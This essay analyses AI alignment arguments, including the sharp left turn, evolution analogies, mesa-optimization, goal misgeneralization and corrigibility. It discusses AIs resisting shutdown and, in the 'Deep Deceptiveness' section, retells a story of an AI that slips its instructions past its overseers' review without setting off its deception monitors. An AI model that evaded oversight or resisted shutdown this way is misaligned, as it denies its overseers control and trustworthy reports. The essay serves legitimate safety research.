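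Pope answered in a long comment under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, where he put the dispute in terms of probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns. Bayes' rule gives

odds of G after seeing the human jump = odds before × P(jump | G) / P(jump | not G).

Pope reads Soares as putting the probability of the human jump close to 1 if G is true and close to 0 if G is false, which would make the jump very strong evidence for G. Pope puts both probabilities close to 1, because he thinks culture would have caused the jump either way. The jump would then leave the odds of G about the same.

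Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of G and sets P(jump | G) to 1. If P(jump | not G) is 0.01, the chance of G rises to 96%. If it is 0.5, the chance rises only to 33%, and if it is 1, the chance stays at 20%. Mowshowitz is right that the jump is some evidence for G as long as P(jump | not G) is lower than P(jump | G), but the evidence could still be too weak to matter. Pope also had a consistent answer to the imagined history, which he considered almost impossible.

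The dispute therefore depends on how well culture explains what happened, and another critic of Pope doubted that anyone understands culture well enough to say. Many animals already pass on more than genes, for example by teaching their young or letting them imitate. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If animals could already learn from each other, it is odd that they did not gain such a large advantage from it. The critic suggested that culture instead began to evolve in its own right once ideas spread faster than they died out, and that this new process led to such things as fire and symbolic language.

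A reader objected that imitation doesn't convey why a technique works, so it gives the next generation little to build on. That is a reasonable defence of Pope's account, but it doesn't justify near certainty in it. If the cause was instead a threshold that nobody has identified, AI development might have one too.

Mowshowitz also argued that AI could have its own version of culture. Pope had accepted that progress might become very fast if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, and Mowshowitz thought both closely resembled people working out how to teach other people. Pope saw little resemblance for research and a moderate one for data. He added that a sharp left turn requires existing alignment to fail as well as fast progress. He expected alignment methods to survive most advances in capability, much as training on human feedback still works when developers find a more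 efficient way to train. Mowshowitz replied that this evidence comes from systems of similar ability, while the dispute is about much more capable ones.

Mowshowitz thought Pope's three conditions were stricter than necessary. In his view, an inner learner doesn't need a billion times more optimization than the outer process, only enough to outpace it. It also doesn't have to be unsupervised. Natural selection still acts on human cultures, and it kept celibate religious communities small, but it has controlled culture less well as cultural change has sped up. Pope replied that he had listed only what it would take to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism. This answers the criticism, but it also means that his list can't be used to judge how likely a jump by some other mechanism is.

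### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he compares the genome to the code that programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. But he thinks Pope explains only how people pass ideas on, and leaves out how they judge ideas and keep building on the good ones. An AI that has absorbed human culture but can't do this for itself may still have a large jump in capability ahead of it.

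Byrnes therefore rebuilt the analogy around a fictional designer called Ev, who lives 100,000 years ago and wants to make people with high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests her design in Africa, adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care about horoscopes and tattoos, eat ice cream, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Hardly anyone wants genetic fitness for its own sake, since people who did would, according to Byrnes, bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

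Ev represents the programmers of a future AI, and her long absence represents a period in which AIs work things out for themselves. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but people changed their situation through their own discoveries, and the old drives then led to behaviour that Ev had never seen in her tests. Byrnes thinks the human case involved more than the removal of a single bottleneck, since Ev would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years. His version doesn't require a sudden jump. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years.

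Pope had already objected to analogies that put programmers in the place of evolution, because programmers choose their methods for entirely different reasons. This objection only partly applies to Ev, who is intelligent and has a sensible reason for every drive she installs. We can observe that people with much the same drives came to live very differently once they had new options. But Ev is fictional, so how much this would surprise her depends on how much foresight the story gives her, and Byrnes hopes that programmers will have more foresight than she does.

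He also accepts that programmers, unlike Ev, can inspect an AI's internals, test it and, above all, supervise it while it works. They might also try to instil the goal they want directly, whereas Ev never made fitness an explicit goal. One commenter added that developers give language models a far more detailed picture of human wishes than Ev's few crude drives provided. Byrnes still leans towards pessimism, because he expects people to build AIs that learn without close supervision and doubts that anyone can predict how an AI's motives will hold up as its ideas and options change.

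### What the example can still support

In a comment on Soares's essay, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued more generally that building an AI will resemble human evolution in some respects and differ from it in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences. In his view, the human example alone therefore can't show whether a proposal does so successfully. Ngo asked Soares what he thought the biggest differences were, and whether raising a child would also count as a real example of developing an intelligence.

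Another researcher in the same discussion described a proposal of this kind. Evolution selects behaviour directly, but some AI designs learn a model of the world and a reward function separately, then use both to plan. The researcher expected this to help alignment generalize, though not nearly enough to solve the problem. Knowing that humans invented contraception does not help assess that claim, which depends on how such a design would work.

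Soares accepted part of this, writing that people can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had. He added that a full case would have to explain why current proposals still fall short. Yudkowsky conceded less. He predicted that readers would find reasons why the human case doesn't carry over to gradient descent, and advised scepticism towards anyone who ignored this warning without offering others just as serious. His advice is fair when a plan has no answer to the warning, but it doesn't show that a proposed answer is wrong.

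The mismatch argument still refutes the assumption that training hard on a simple objective must produce a mind that wants it. That is enough for item 16's narrow conclusion, but a single case can't show how often gradient descent would fail this way, or how far the resulting goal would be from the intended one. The argument gives even less support to item 17, the claim that developers have no general way to choose or check what goes on inside an AI. Natural selection can't plan ahead or inspect a brain, so its results can't show how well people would do if they tried.

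The timing argument is still a reason not to rely too much on a long record of good behaviour. People's drives served their genes well for many thousands of years, until people created options that their ancestors had never had. An AI able to make discoveries on its own could also create new options for itself, whether that took a week or a decade. But if Pope is even roughly right about culture, the size and speed of the human jump are a poor guide to what AI will do, and forecasts of a sharp left turn have to be based on how AI systems themselves learn.

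## Do the 2022 arguments need a mesa-optimizer?

Anyone who bases a forecast of a sharp left turn on how AI systems learn has to say what kind of system they mean. In the strict 2019 sense, a mesa-optimizer is a network that runs its own search. Evidence that training doesn't produce such networks would defeat Yudkowsky and Soares's case if they were describing mesa-optimizers in that sense, but it would matter much less if they were describing any very capable system.

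Readers have connected the 2022 arguments with mesa-optimization in three ways. Some treat the sharp left turn as inner misalignment combined with a jump in capability, which would make the argument depend on mesa-optimization. Others think Soares replaced mesa-optimization with a different explanation, in which competence has a common core and the goal can vary. A third group sees little difference between the two explanations, because they regard mesa-optimization as a publishable version of something MIRI had been saying for years.

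### The wording of the two texts

Neither Yudkowsky's list nor Soares's essay contains "mesa". In the copy of the list on MIRI's website, "inner" occurs 14 times. Nine are in items 16 to 19, where Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot choose an AI's goal, and one is in the heading above them. Items 21 and 22, where he argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment, each contain the word once. The other two uses have little to do with goals. In item 15 he calls the product of natural selection an "inner general intelligence", and in item 32 he writes that an AI that imitates human writing very well might have to contain "inner intelligences" that work out what people would say.

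Soares doesn't use the word "inner" in his essay. The 2019 paper comes up only in the comments, where someone recommends it as introductory reading. In the follow-up, Soares uses the phrase "inner alignment" in only one exchange with an imagined opponent, who brings it up first.

These counts are weak evidence, because Soares could have described a mesa-optimizer without calling it one. Item 22 is more informative. Yudkowsky writes there that capabilities generalize once training has put them into something "optimized enough to become a powerful inner optimizer". This is the closest either text comes to saying that the AI is a mesa-optimizer. But he presents the inner optimizer as a result of heavy training, and explains it by the simple structure he thinks all complicated minds share. He doesn't say that it has to search using an explicit objective.

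### Inner misalignment plus a jump

A commenter on Soares's follow-up gave the clearest version of the view that the argument depends on inner misalignment. The commenter looked for reasons to expect a sharp left turn and found four candidates. An AI might contain optimizers with the wrong goal. It might seize control of its reward signal or seek power. Its capabilities might jump. Or it might do much of its learning between steps of gradient descent, before developers could correct it.

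Not all of these would make an AI's goal wrong. The commenter pointed out that a jump in capability doesn't give an AI a wrong goal, although it makes a wrong goal far more dangerous. Similarly, learning between gradient steps might defeat attempts to correct the goal without having made it wrong. The wrong goal would then have to come from somewhere else, and inner misalignment is an obvious source.

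Some of Soares's wording supports this, since it implies that the fault exists before the jump in capabilities. In his essay, he writes that when an AI's capabilities leap forward, its alignment properties are "revealed to be shallow". In the follow-up, he imagines that after the sharp left turn an AI has "misalignments which it previously didn't notice within itself", and that these suddenly matter.

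*Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, a later review of Soares's essay, describes how training could produce such a fault. A network in reinforcement learning may at first run a loose collection of heuristics that together more or less serve some goals. Pursuing goals more effectively improves its score, so gradient descent pushes the network towards being a more coherent agent. But such an agent stores its goals differently from the heuristics, and it may outscore them even if its goals are different. Gradient descent therefore favours the coherent agent whether or not it keeps the goals the heuristics served. The reviewer also imagines that one part of the network is slightly better at planning than the rest. Each update then makes the whole network a little more like that part, whose goals may differ from what all the parts achieved together.

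The coherent agent in this story could well be a mesa-optimizer. The version in which one part spreads is close to the picture Hubinger and colleagues had warned against, in which a small agent emerges inside a network. The other version, in which the whole network becomes more coherent, avoids that problem. The reviewer admitted that they had not worked on the subject and did not understand it well, and gave no evidence that training behaves this way.

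In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope also takes the argument's supporters to claim that gradient descent will create an "inner thing" that gains capabilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. This requires a fast learner, which need not be a mesa-optimizer. For example, an AI could improve quickly by writing notes for its own later use, without explicitly representing any objective.

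The commenter on the follow-up asked why, if inner misalignment causes the sharp left turn, Soares concentrated on failures that arise only once somebody has built an AGI. Researchers already had examples of inner misalignment, so they could presumably work on the problem in current systems.

Soares had discussed one such attempt in the follow-up. Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and others had made a benchmark from images of faces with words written on them. In the labelled images the expression and the word always agree, so either could explain the labels. In some of the unlabelled images they disagree. The algorithm is supposed to detect the ambiguity, form a candidate goal for each feature, and have a person label, say, a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. This is another form of the red-door problem. Armstrong hoped to extend the approach to other kinds of AI, so that a system's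 goals would update whenever its model of the world changed.

Soares thought that asking for labels was a shallow idea, though worth implementing. He thought it would help developers show an AI which concept they meant, provided they could already get a powerful AI to pursue that concept, but he didn't see how it would help them do that. He would presumably have answered the commenter similarly, by saying that current examples of inner misalignment don't include the hard part. That answer is good only if something important changes when an AI becomes generally competent. Otherwise, the commenter is right, and researchers can study the whole problem in existing systems.

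### A core of competence and a free goal

The exchange in which "inner alignment" appears is the best evidence that Soares had a different explanation in mind. He imagines talking to what he calls a fairly straw version of someone like Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah. The opponent says that natural selection never tried to align humans with genetic fitness, so a little cleverness in exposing inner-misaligned behaviour to gradient descent might fix the problem. When Soares asks for a specific idea, the opponent proposes training the AI "while being aware of inner alignment issues" and hoping for the best. Soares replies that this doesn't even start to address the fact that capabilities fall into an attractor and alignment doesn't.

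Soares counts the proposal to train with inner alignment in mind among nine or more approaches that he thinks assume the key problems away or hope to avoid them. This suggests that he doesn't see the sharp left turn as only inner misalignment in a more capable system, since the proposal would then at least target the right problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, because he also objected to the proposal's vagueness. He offered to compare lists of training tools and said that a tool that surprised him could change his mind. He wanted such a tool to produce alignment that would survive the sharp left turn, which is inner alignment in the wide sense.

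The attractor also suggests an answer to the commenter who asked where the wrong goal comes from. An AI's goal can be wrong just because nothing made it right. Soares can therefore argue that the goal is likely to be wrong without first showing that training produced a search process with a faulty objective.

His account of how alignment fails doesn't require a mesa-objective either. In the essay, Soares describes an AI's trained willingness to be shut down as a set of reflexes, intuitions or much stranger patterns of behaviour, which are overridden by its incentive to survive. He adds that an AI need not slide far into the capabilities well to do impressive things. Humans are better than chimpanzees at an enormous number of skills, yet he doesn't consider humans "all that lawful in an absolute sense". An AI could therefore be dangerous long before it resembled an ideal optimizer.

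The survey *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* suggests that people can accept inner misalignment and still doubt the rest of MIRI's argument. Item 16, on inner misalignment, was among the items with the most agreement, while items 21 and 22 divided the team. One respondent mostly rejected item 12, which says that high intelligence greatly changes an AI's situation, because it relied on a sharp left turn, which the respondent thought unlikely. The survey is small, and it didn't separate whether respondents agreed with a statement from how much they thought it mattered. Still, the team evidently didn't treat the common core as a consequence of inner misalignment.

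Soares's imagined AI behaves well before the sharp left turn and badly afterwards. If the AI already had a slightly wrong goal, inner misalignment explains the change. If it had only trained habits and no settled goal, a goal must have formed as it became more capable, and Soares doesn't explain how. His main example fits the first case, because people who use contraception are still acting on drives that their ancestors had.

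An AI is inner misaligned in the wide sense if its training objective was correct but it competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This is what he is arguing for, so it can't be a premise of his argument. The argument could depend on inner misalignment only in the narrow sense, which requires a mesa-optimizer.

### A publishable form of an older idea

Yudkowsky complained in his list that nobody else had written it. In the comments, someone who had co-written the 2019 paper offered five safety concerns that the list seemed to lack. Another commenter praised the paper but imagined Yudkowsky reacting to it with "someone made 'demons' palatable enough to publish", rather than feeling that he was learning something new about intelligence.

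This was a guess about what Yudkowsky thought, but it fits the paper's stated aim of replacing the older framework of optimization daemons. If "daemon", "mesa-optimizer" and "powerful inner optimizer" all mean the same thing, whether the 2022 arguments need a mesa-optimizer may be only a question of vocabulary.

One of the co-author's five concerns suggests that it is more than that. Developers might set up training to favour algorithms they expect to be safe, such as simple ones. If the trained network then runs its own search over algorithms, that search may not favour the same ones, and the developers would lose the benefit of their setup. This difficulty arises only when a network does its own search. Yudkowsky replied that he had, to a noticeable extent, been trying to list difficulties "more central than those". If his argument depended on mesa-optimizers, he would probably have considered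 a problem specific to them more central.

A third participant in the discussion compared the mesa-optimizer scenario with item 14, which is about problems that first appear in dangerous situations. The participant called the scenario a sharp example of Yudkowsky's more general idea that different difficulties may appear at different levels of capability. Calling it an example seems more accurate than calling the difference a change of name, because the general argument can still hold if one example is wrong.

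The 2019 paper and the 2022 texts also make different claims. Hubinger and colleagues defined a mesa-optimizer by its internal algorithm, so researchers could in principle test for one by examining a network. They wrote that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective did not, but they didn't argue that capabilities generalize better as a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares did argue this, and they based it on the common core. It is fair to say that mesa-optimization grew out of MIRI's older idea, but that history doesn't show which premises the later arguments need.

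### Removing one premise at a time

A more direct test is to remove each premise in turn and see what no longer follows.

| Premise | Which text uses it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has an explicit internal objective | Neither relies on it; Yudkowsky comes closest in items 19 and 22 | The diagnosis of a misaligned mesa-optimizer, and any plan to find the objective and read it |
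| Training fixed the AI's goal before its capabilities jumped | Yudkowsky in items 16 and 17; Soares when he calls the earlier alignment shallow | The expectation that weaker systems already contain the fault |
| Competence has a common core | Yudkowsky in items 21, 22 and 24; Soares in the attractor well | The main reason to expect competence to extend far beyond training |
| Little constrains the goal outside the training cases | Yudkowsky in items 21 and 22; Soares in the free parameter | The claim that alignment falls behind capabilities |
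| Many later gains come from outside training | Soares, mainly in the follow-up; Yudkowsky briefly in item 15 | Soares's answer to Hebbar, who argued that gradients could improve the goal along with the skills |
| Instrumental pressure defeats trained constraints | Yudkowsky in items 23 and 24; Soares on shutdown and low impact | The claim that greater competence breaks alignment that training had achieved |

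The 2022 arguments are weakened least by removing the explicit internal objective. A defender of the capabilities-generalization argument wrote in another discussion that very capable AIs would probably not have clean internal descriptions of the outcomes they were aiming for. The defender was inferring an AI's aims from its behaviour. If this is right, developers can't check the AI's objective, because it isn't written down anywhere in the network.

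Whether training fixed the AI's goal matters more for what developers can do than for whether the conclusion follows, since the AI may end up with a goal that nobody chose either way. One reader noticed that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" can mean either that an AI's honesty works in fewer situations than its reasoning does, or that developers train for both competence and alignment and get only competence. Byrnes made a similar distinction in a comment under *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. Optimists argue that an AI with a robust motivation to obey will obey in a wide variety of situations, and he asks whether the AI has that motivation in the first place. If it doesn't, good enough tools might reveal this before the AI becomes dangerous, but they can't find a goal that hasn't formed yet.

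Without a common core of competence, an AI with the wrong goal would often fail in unfamiliar situations, like a maze agent that can't find its way around new mazes. Items 16 to 19 would still be reasons to think developers can't choose an AI's goal. But there would be much less reason to expect a sharp left turn, and an AI with the wrong goal would usually be less dangerous.

The argument depends just as much on the goal being free to vary. One critic objected that any good utility function is defined in terms of an AI's model of the world, so it should generalize as that model improves. The critic also suggested that empowering others, which roughly means increasing their ability to shape their own future, is a natural attractor for alignment, but conceded that an AI might be drawn more strongly towards empowering itself. A better model of the world also helps less than the critic suggests,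 since understanding a goal doesn't make an AI adopt it.

Learning outside training makes developers' position worse, but the sharp left turn could happen without it. In the reviewer's story about heuristics, gradient descent itself produces the coherent agent. That agent could end up with the wrong goal even if every gain in competence came from training, as long as several goals scored equally well on the training cases.

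If trained constraints could withstand instrumental pressure, a very capable AI might still have the wrong goal, but it would let people switch it off and try again. Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to the lack of second chances, so his argument depends heavily on the premise that trained constraints would give way. That premise assumes an AI that chooses its actions by their consequences, but the AI need not represent its objective explicitly.

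The capabilities-generalization argument therefore rests mainly on the common core and the free goal, and instrumental pressure adds much of the danger. None of these requires a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. Soares's essay fits the replacement reading best, while Yudkowsky still uses the language of inner alignment in items 16 to 19 of his list, but in the wide sense.

### Can developers avoid building optimizers?

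Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers might not have to solve inner alignment if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. Yudkowsky's item 22 makes this look impractical. If training an AI to be generally competent turns it into a powerful inner optimizer, developers can prevent that only by giving up general competence.

The toy model in the 2019 paper, in which variety favours internal search, points the same way. Suppose the training budget is 10,000 bits and there are 100 kinds of situation. A network that does no search gets 100 bits of tuning for each. If developers spend half the budget on producing a network that can do 20 bits of search, the total for each kind of situation is

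5,000 / 100 + 20 = 70 bits,

so the search isn't worth its cost. With a million kinds of situation, the network without search gets only 0.01 bits for each, while the one that searches still gets just over 20. A ban on search would cost developers nothing in the first case and nearly everything in the second.

The model assumes that each kind of situation needs its own policy. If one rule of thumb works in thousands of them, a network can handle far more variety without searching. Yudkowsky thinks that very different problems have a common structure, so whether general competence requires search depends on what that structure is. The DeepMind group that divided the sharp left turn into separate claims guessed that this structure might be consequentialism (choosing actions by their consequences), expected utility maximization, or, more loosely, "doing things for reasons".

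People usually act for reasons without comparing their options against an explicit objective, and other minds could do the same. Developers would therefore have to prevent every dangerous kind of goal-directed behaviour, not just mesa-optimizers in the strict sense. That is much harder than keeping one type of algorithm out of a network.

Eric Drexler proposed something like this. As Soares summarizes it, developers would divide AI into separate services, each of which would help with part of a difficult problem without having goals about the future. Soares answered that such services would either miss the heart of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. This reply assumes that competence can't be divided up, which is close to assuming the common core. His other reply doesn't depend on any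 theory of minds. Even if the services were safe, he expected somebody else's undivided AI to end the world before people using the services could prevent it.

Several DeepMind respondents were less willing to give up on limited systems. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, two of them rejected item 5, which says very weak systems are not enough, and argued the field should work on reducing the risk with somewhat narrow AI. Another thought such AI could help people cooperate. The group listed as a crux whether consequentialism is a powerful attractor and how hard it would be to avoid systems that reason this way without limit. If it is a strong attractor, the 2019 way out is unavailable, but if it is weak, developers may be able to get much of the competence they want without consequentialism. Neither 2022 text contains evidence about AI systems that would settle this.

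In item 22, the inner optimizer is therefore a prediction rather than an assumption. If very capable networks turned out to contain nothing like an optimizer, this would count against the common core as Yudkowsky describes it, but it would not affect the claim in item 17 that developers have no general way to choose or check what training puts into a network.

### What the free parameter assumes

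Soares does assume that a capable AGI optimizes for something. In his account, "what the AGI is optimizing for" is the free parameter in the capabilities well, which can take many values. He describes one of the central technical problems as how to "aim optimization". His argument would not apply to an AI that was extremely good at forecasting the weather and did nothing else with its abilities, because that AI would be competent without optimizing for anything in the world.

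Hubinger and colleagues made a similar assumption in the 2019 paper. They wrote in a footnote that their ultimate worry was optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and they assumed that a system which searches has enough structure to make a coherent objective likely. They considered this reasonable, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect coherent goals to come with general competence. Their argument therefore depends less on search, but they still have to show that competence brings goals with it.

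How coherent an AI's goals have to be depends on the argument's conclusion. In its sequel on the sharp left turn, the DeepMind group distinguished a weak sense of goal-directedness, which includes humans and allows for inconsistent preferences, from a strong sense, which requires an AI to maximize expected utility. Weak goal-directedness may be enough for an AI to resist shutdown, since even a person with confused priorities can badly want to finish something. The claim that a nearly correct goal would still be fatal requires something closer to strong goal-directedness. The group reasoned that if an AI maximized expected utility, only a small set of utility functions would be compatible with human interests.

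The group doubted that a sharp left turn would produce a maximizer. Humans became more goal-directed as they got better at planning and modelling the world, but they still have many inconsistent preferences. Soares's remark that humans are not very lawful supports this doubt. A badly aimed AI might still leave survivors if it wanted a mixture of things, including some that were good for people. Yudkowsky would count that as success.

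Training also doesn't have to set the free parameter. If many utility functions are stable under reflection, as Yudkowsky holds, an AI with muddled motives could arrive at any of several goals by reflecting on those motives. Before it did, its developers might find no wrong objective inside it, however carefully they looked. The strongest evidence against the argument would be very capable AIs that pursued no consistent goal across situations, even with the freedom and time to pursue one.

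## Did Soares and Yudkowsky keep the inner-alignment language after 2022?

Soares and Yudkowsky have largely restated their 2022 arguments without the vocabulary of mesa-optimization, as they should be able to if the arguments don't need a mesa-optimizer. In spring 2023, Soares published two posts about how training can go wrong, and neither uses the phrase "inner alignment". In September 2025, he and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter restates part of the case in everyday words.

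### Why Soares objected to "misgeneralization"

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (April 2023), Soares describes two AIs that behave identically in training. Both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen when someone needs to talk. The first AI cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness matches ours only in ordinary cases. Once it is powerful, it locks every human in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second AI was never trying to make people happy. It has a mixture of goals, such as basic desires for energy and memory, that happened to balance out to pleasant behaviour in training. When it becomes more capable, that balance breaks, and the AI spends most of the universe on things that have little to do with happiness.

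Soares thought these failures needed different remedies. To prevent the opiate cells, developers would have to make the AI's concept of happiness match their own even in extreme cases that only a powerful AI could bring about. To prevent the other outcome, they would have to get the AI to care about one particular concept instead of a jumble of things. He complained that researchers lumped both problems together as "goal misgeneralization".

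He thought the word was misleading for both AIs, but especially for the one with mixed goals. When primates became clever enough to invent condoms, they were not extending a concept of genetic fitness in some odd direction, because they had hardly any such concept. He also worried that lumping the problems together made them easy to dismiss. People told him that a smarter AI would surely know what we mean by happiness, and he agreed that GPT-4 could already explain why the opiate cells don't count. He thought the difficulty was getting the AI to pursue the concept it understands.

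Soares's objection applies more to the word "misgeneralization" than to its published definitions. Primates that use condoms would count as misgeneralizing under Langosco and colleagues' definition, which depends on how an agent behaves and not on which concepts it has. One commenter defended the term on similar grounds, arguing that "generalization" is just whatever an agent does outside its training situations, and "mis" expresses the programmer's judgment that it did the wrong thing. Another replied that the word still suggests there is a natural, correct way to generalize. This complaint is fair from anyone who thinks, as Soares does, that little in training picks out the intended goal.

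Some readers tried to describe the two cases in the older terms. One thought the opiate cells were an outer alignment failure and the mixed goals an inner one. Another, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on goal misgeneralization, classified them the same way, reasoning that an AI rewarded for making people happy does well by its training objective when it drugs them. Whether the opiate cells are an outer failure depends on how the reward would score them, which Soares leaves open. If the reward measured only how happy people felt, the fault was in the reward. If it would have scored the cells badly, the AI learned the wrong concept from a correct reward, which is an inner alignment failure in the wide sense.

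Soares sorted failures by what the AI ends up wanting, not by which two objectives fail to match, which is how the 2019 distinction between inner and outer alignment is used. The AI with mixed goals fits that distinction especially badly because it may have no single mesa-objective to compare with the base objective.

### Deception without a deceptive goal

Soares had posted *Deep Deceptiveness* a few weeks earlier, on March 20, 2023. He wrote it after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that training an AI not to deceive people had a decent chance of working. He accepted the familiar objections that developers may not recognize deceptive thoughts, or may only teach the AI to hide such thoughts, but he thought there was a deeper problem, which he explained through a long story.

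In the story, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Training has given it internal mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards deception. While checking a very long set of instructions for flaws, it notices that long messages have caused growing delays in the past. From this trend, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that this message will stall the laboratory for 200 years. The delays happen because the operators stop to review long messages. But thinking about how to avoid review is a step towards deception, so the mechanisms shut down the AI's reasoning whenever it gets close to the real explanation.

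Another part of the AI, whose job is to get stalled work moving, tries a method that has helped before. It translates the problem into an abstract graph and searches for a route to the goal. The graph includes the operators as nodes, weighted by how carefully each one tends to check the AI's messages. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. The AI has now found a way to get its instructions past its overseers, although no step looked deceptive to the mechanisms that monitor for deception. Developers could extend those mechanisms to abstract graphs, but this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic through a network.

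Soares thought the root of the problem was that deceiving the operators really would help the AI with its task, and that a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts about the world. He saw two solutions. Developers could build an AI for which deception would never be useful, or they could keep the AI from ever combining its ways of thinking to discover that deception is useful. He thought the second was possible in principle, but only for people who understood the AI's mind far better than anyone did then.

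This differs from deceptive alignment in the 2019 paper, because the laboratory AI isn't protecting an objective from training and needs no goal beyond finishing its experiments. Soares said in a footnote that he hadn't checked how his use of "deception" related to "deceptive alignment". His story is closer to Yudkowsky's example of the system trained to say that 222 + 222 = 555, whose general method gets around the special case.

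Soares called his story fanciful and unlikely, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it would operate. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, read a draft and asked why the AI would get around its inhibitions in such an elaborate way when a more mundane one might work. Soares thought this was a good question and didn't have a full answer. Xu also thought that people who want to train AIs not to deceive mostly have in mind training them to report their internal workings faithfully, not just penalizing deception. Soares replied that this training would have a similar problem, because an AI can understand its own workings without caring whether it reports them.

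The story also assumes that training produces a filter on certain thoughts. An AI that actually cared about not misleading its operators would have a reason to check what the solution to its graph problem meant before acting on it. Soares could answer that developers don't know how to instil that kind of care, but that answer relies on item 17 of Yudkowsky's list, and the story adds no support for it.

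### The argument in the 2025 book

*IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", explains why the AI would want the wrong things. The book's website has articles for each chapter, which MIRI staff helped assemble.

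One of these articles explains why an AI might pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours, and it would most likely acquire many such preferences. Any of these could lead it to paint the barn in training. Its behaviour results from a balance between these drives, which depends on how intelligent the AI is and what it encounters, so the balance may shift once the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings.

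*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains why training would produce such drives. A squirrel could in theory store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and have offspring, but it would need to understand winter, eating and mating. Its ancestors had to get through the winter before they had brains capable of this, and an instinct for hoarding was much easier for natural selection to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent similarly reinforces whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away. They suspect this is how chatbots acquired an impulse to flatter their users, even users at risk of psychosis.

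They add that even if training produced only coherent planners, the data wouldn't clearly separate an AI that wants to help people from one that wants people to say it has helped. The book therefore keeps both of the failures Soares distinguished in 2023, the jumble of drives and the single wrong concept, but mostly discusses the jumble.

The evolutionary evidence mostly repeats the mismatch argument, but Soares and Yudkowsky add a playful online poll. They asked whether people would pay $1 to have one of their chromosomes added to a million children born the next year. People have 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 1,000,000 / 46 ≈ 21,739 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused, and only 30% accepted at a price of $10,000. Soares and Yudkowsky advise against taking the results very seriously, because the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter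 followers and the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

"Inner alignment", "mesa-optimizer" and "sharp left turn" do not appear in either article, or in two others on the website that compare AI training with evolution and discuss the good behaviour of current AIs. The articles use "inner" only as an ordinary adjective, in phrases such as "inner goals" and "inner machinery". Authors writing for the general public would probably drop these terms anyway, so the absence of the terms is weak evidence by itself. The posts from 2023 are better evidence, because Soares wrote them for researchers who knew the terms.

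The chapter continues one of the two 2022 arguments, the one in items 16 and 17, that training doesn't instil its own objective and that developers can't choose what it instils instead. The four articles don't use the idea of a common core of competence, on which the capabilities-generalization argument rests. They start from the premise that an AI will become much smarter and discuss what it would then pursue.

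The shifting balance also explains where an AI's bad goal comes from if the AI behaves well before the sharp left turn, which Soares's 2022 essay left unexplained. On the newer account, the drives were there all along, and only their combined effect changes. That should make current systems more useful to study, since they would already contain those drives. Yudkowsky and Soares resist this conclusion in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, arguing that an AI might modify itself or a new kind of algorithm might replace today's models, and that either could make what researchers had learned useless.

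### Carlsmith: do strange motives have to be fatal?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he responded to the book, doubts that AI motives will be as alien as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. Squirrels had to store food before they could understand winter, whereas a language model learns early in its development, from human writing, what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. Carlsmith grants that a model could understand these concepts without caring about them, but thinks their early presence makes them more likely to shape its motives. He also objects to treating every strange chatbot failure as evidence that alignment is hard while giving no weight to the many cases in which chatbots behave well in new situations.

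Carlsmith's main objection applies even if an AI's motives are strange. He accepts that if an AI pursues slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power, it will create a world with almost nothing of value to people. But he sees this as a reason not to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI that runs the future without accepting correction. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. This depends mostly on how the AI regards such actions, much as some people refuse to lie whatever the benefits.

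Such an AI can tolerate more error in its motives. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier that may be reliable enough for real use even though doctored pictures can fool it in ways that would never fool a person. Likewise, an AI's reasons for rejecting rogue actions can be alien, as long as it rejects them in the situations it actually encounters.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is a better target than a sovereign, but they expect attempts to build a corrigible AI to fail too. Soares gives his most direct reason in *Deep Deceptiveness*, where a laboratory AI is trained to refuse a forbidden act but gets around that training without ever considering the act. Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its scruples don't rule out, and that alien motives make it harder to predict where those scruples will apply.

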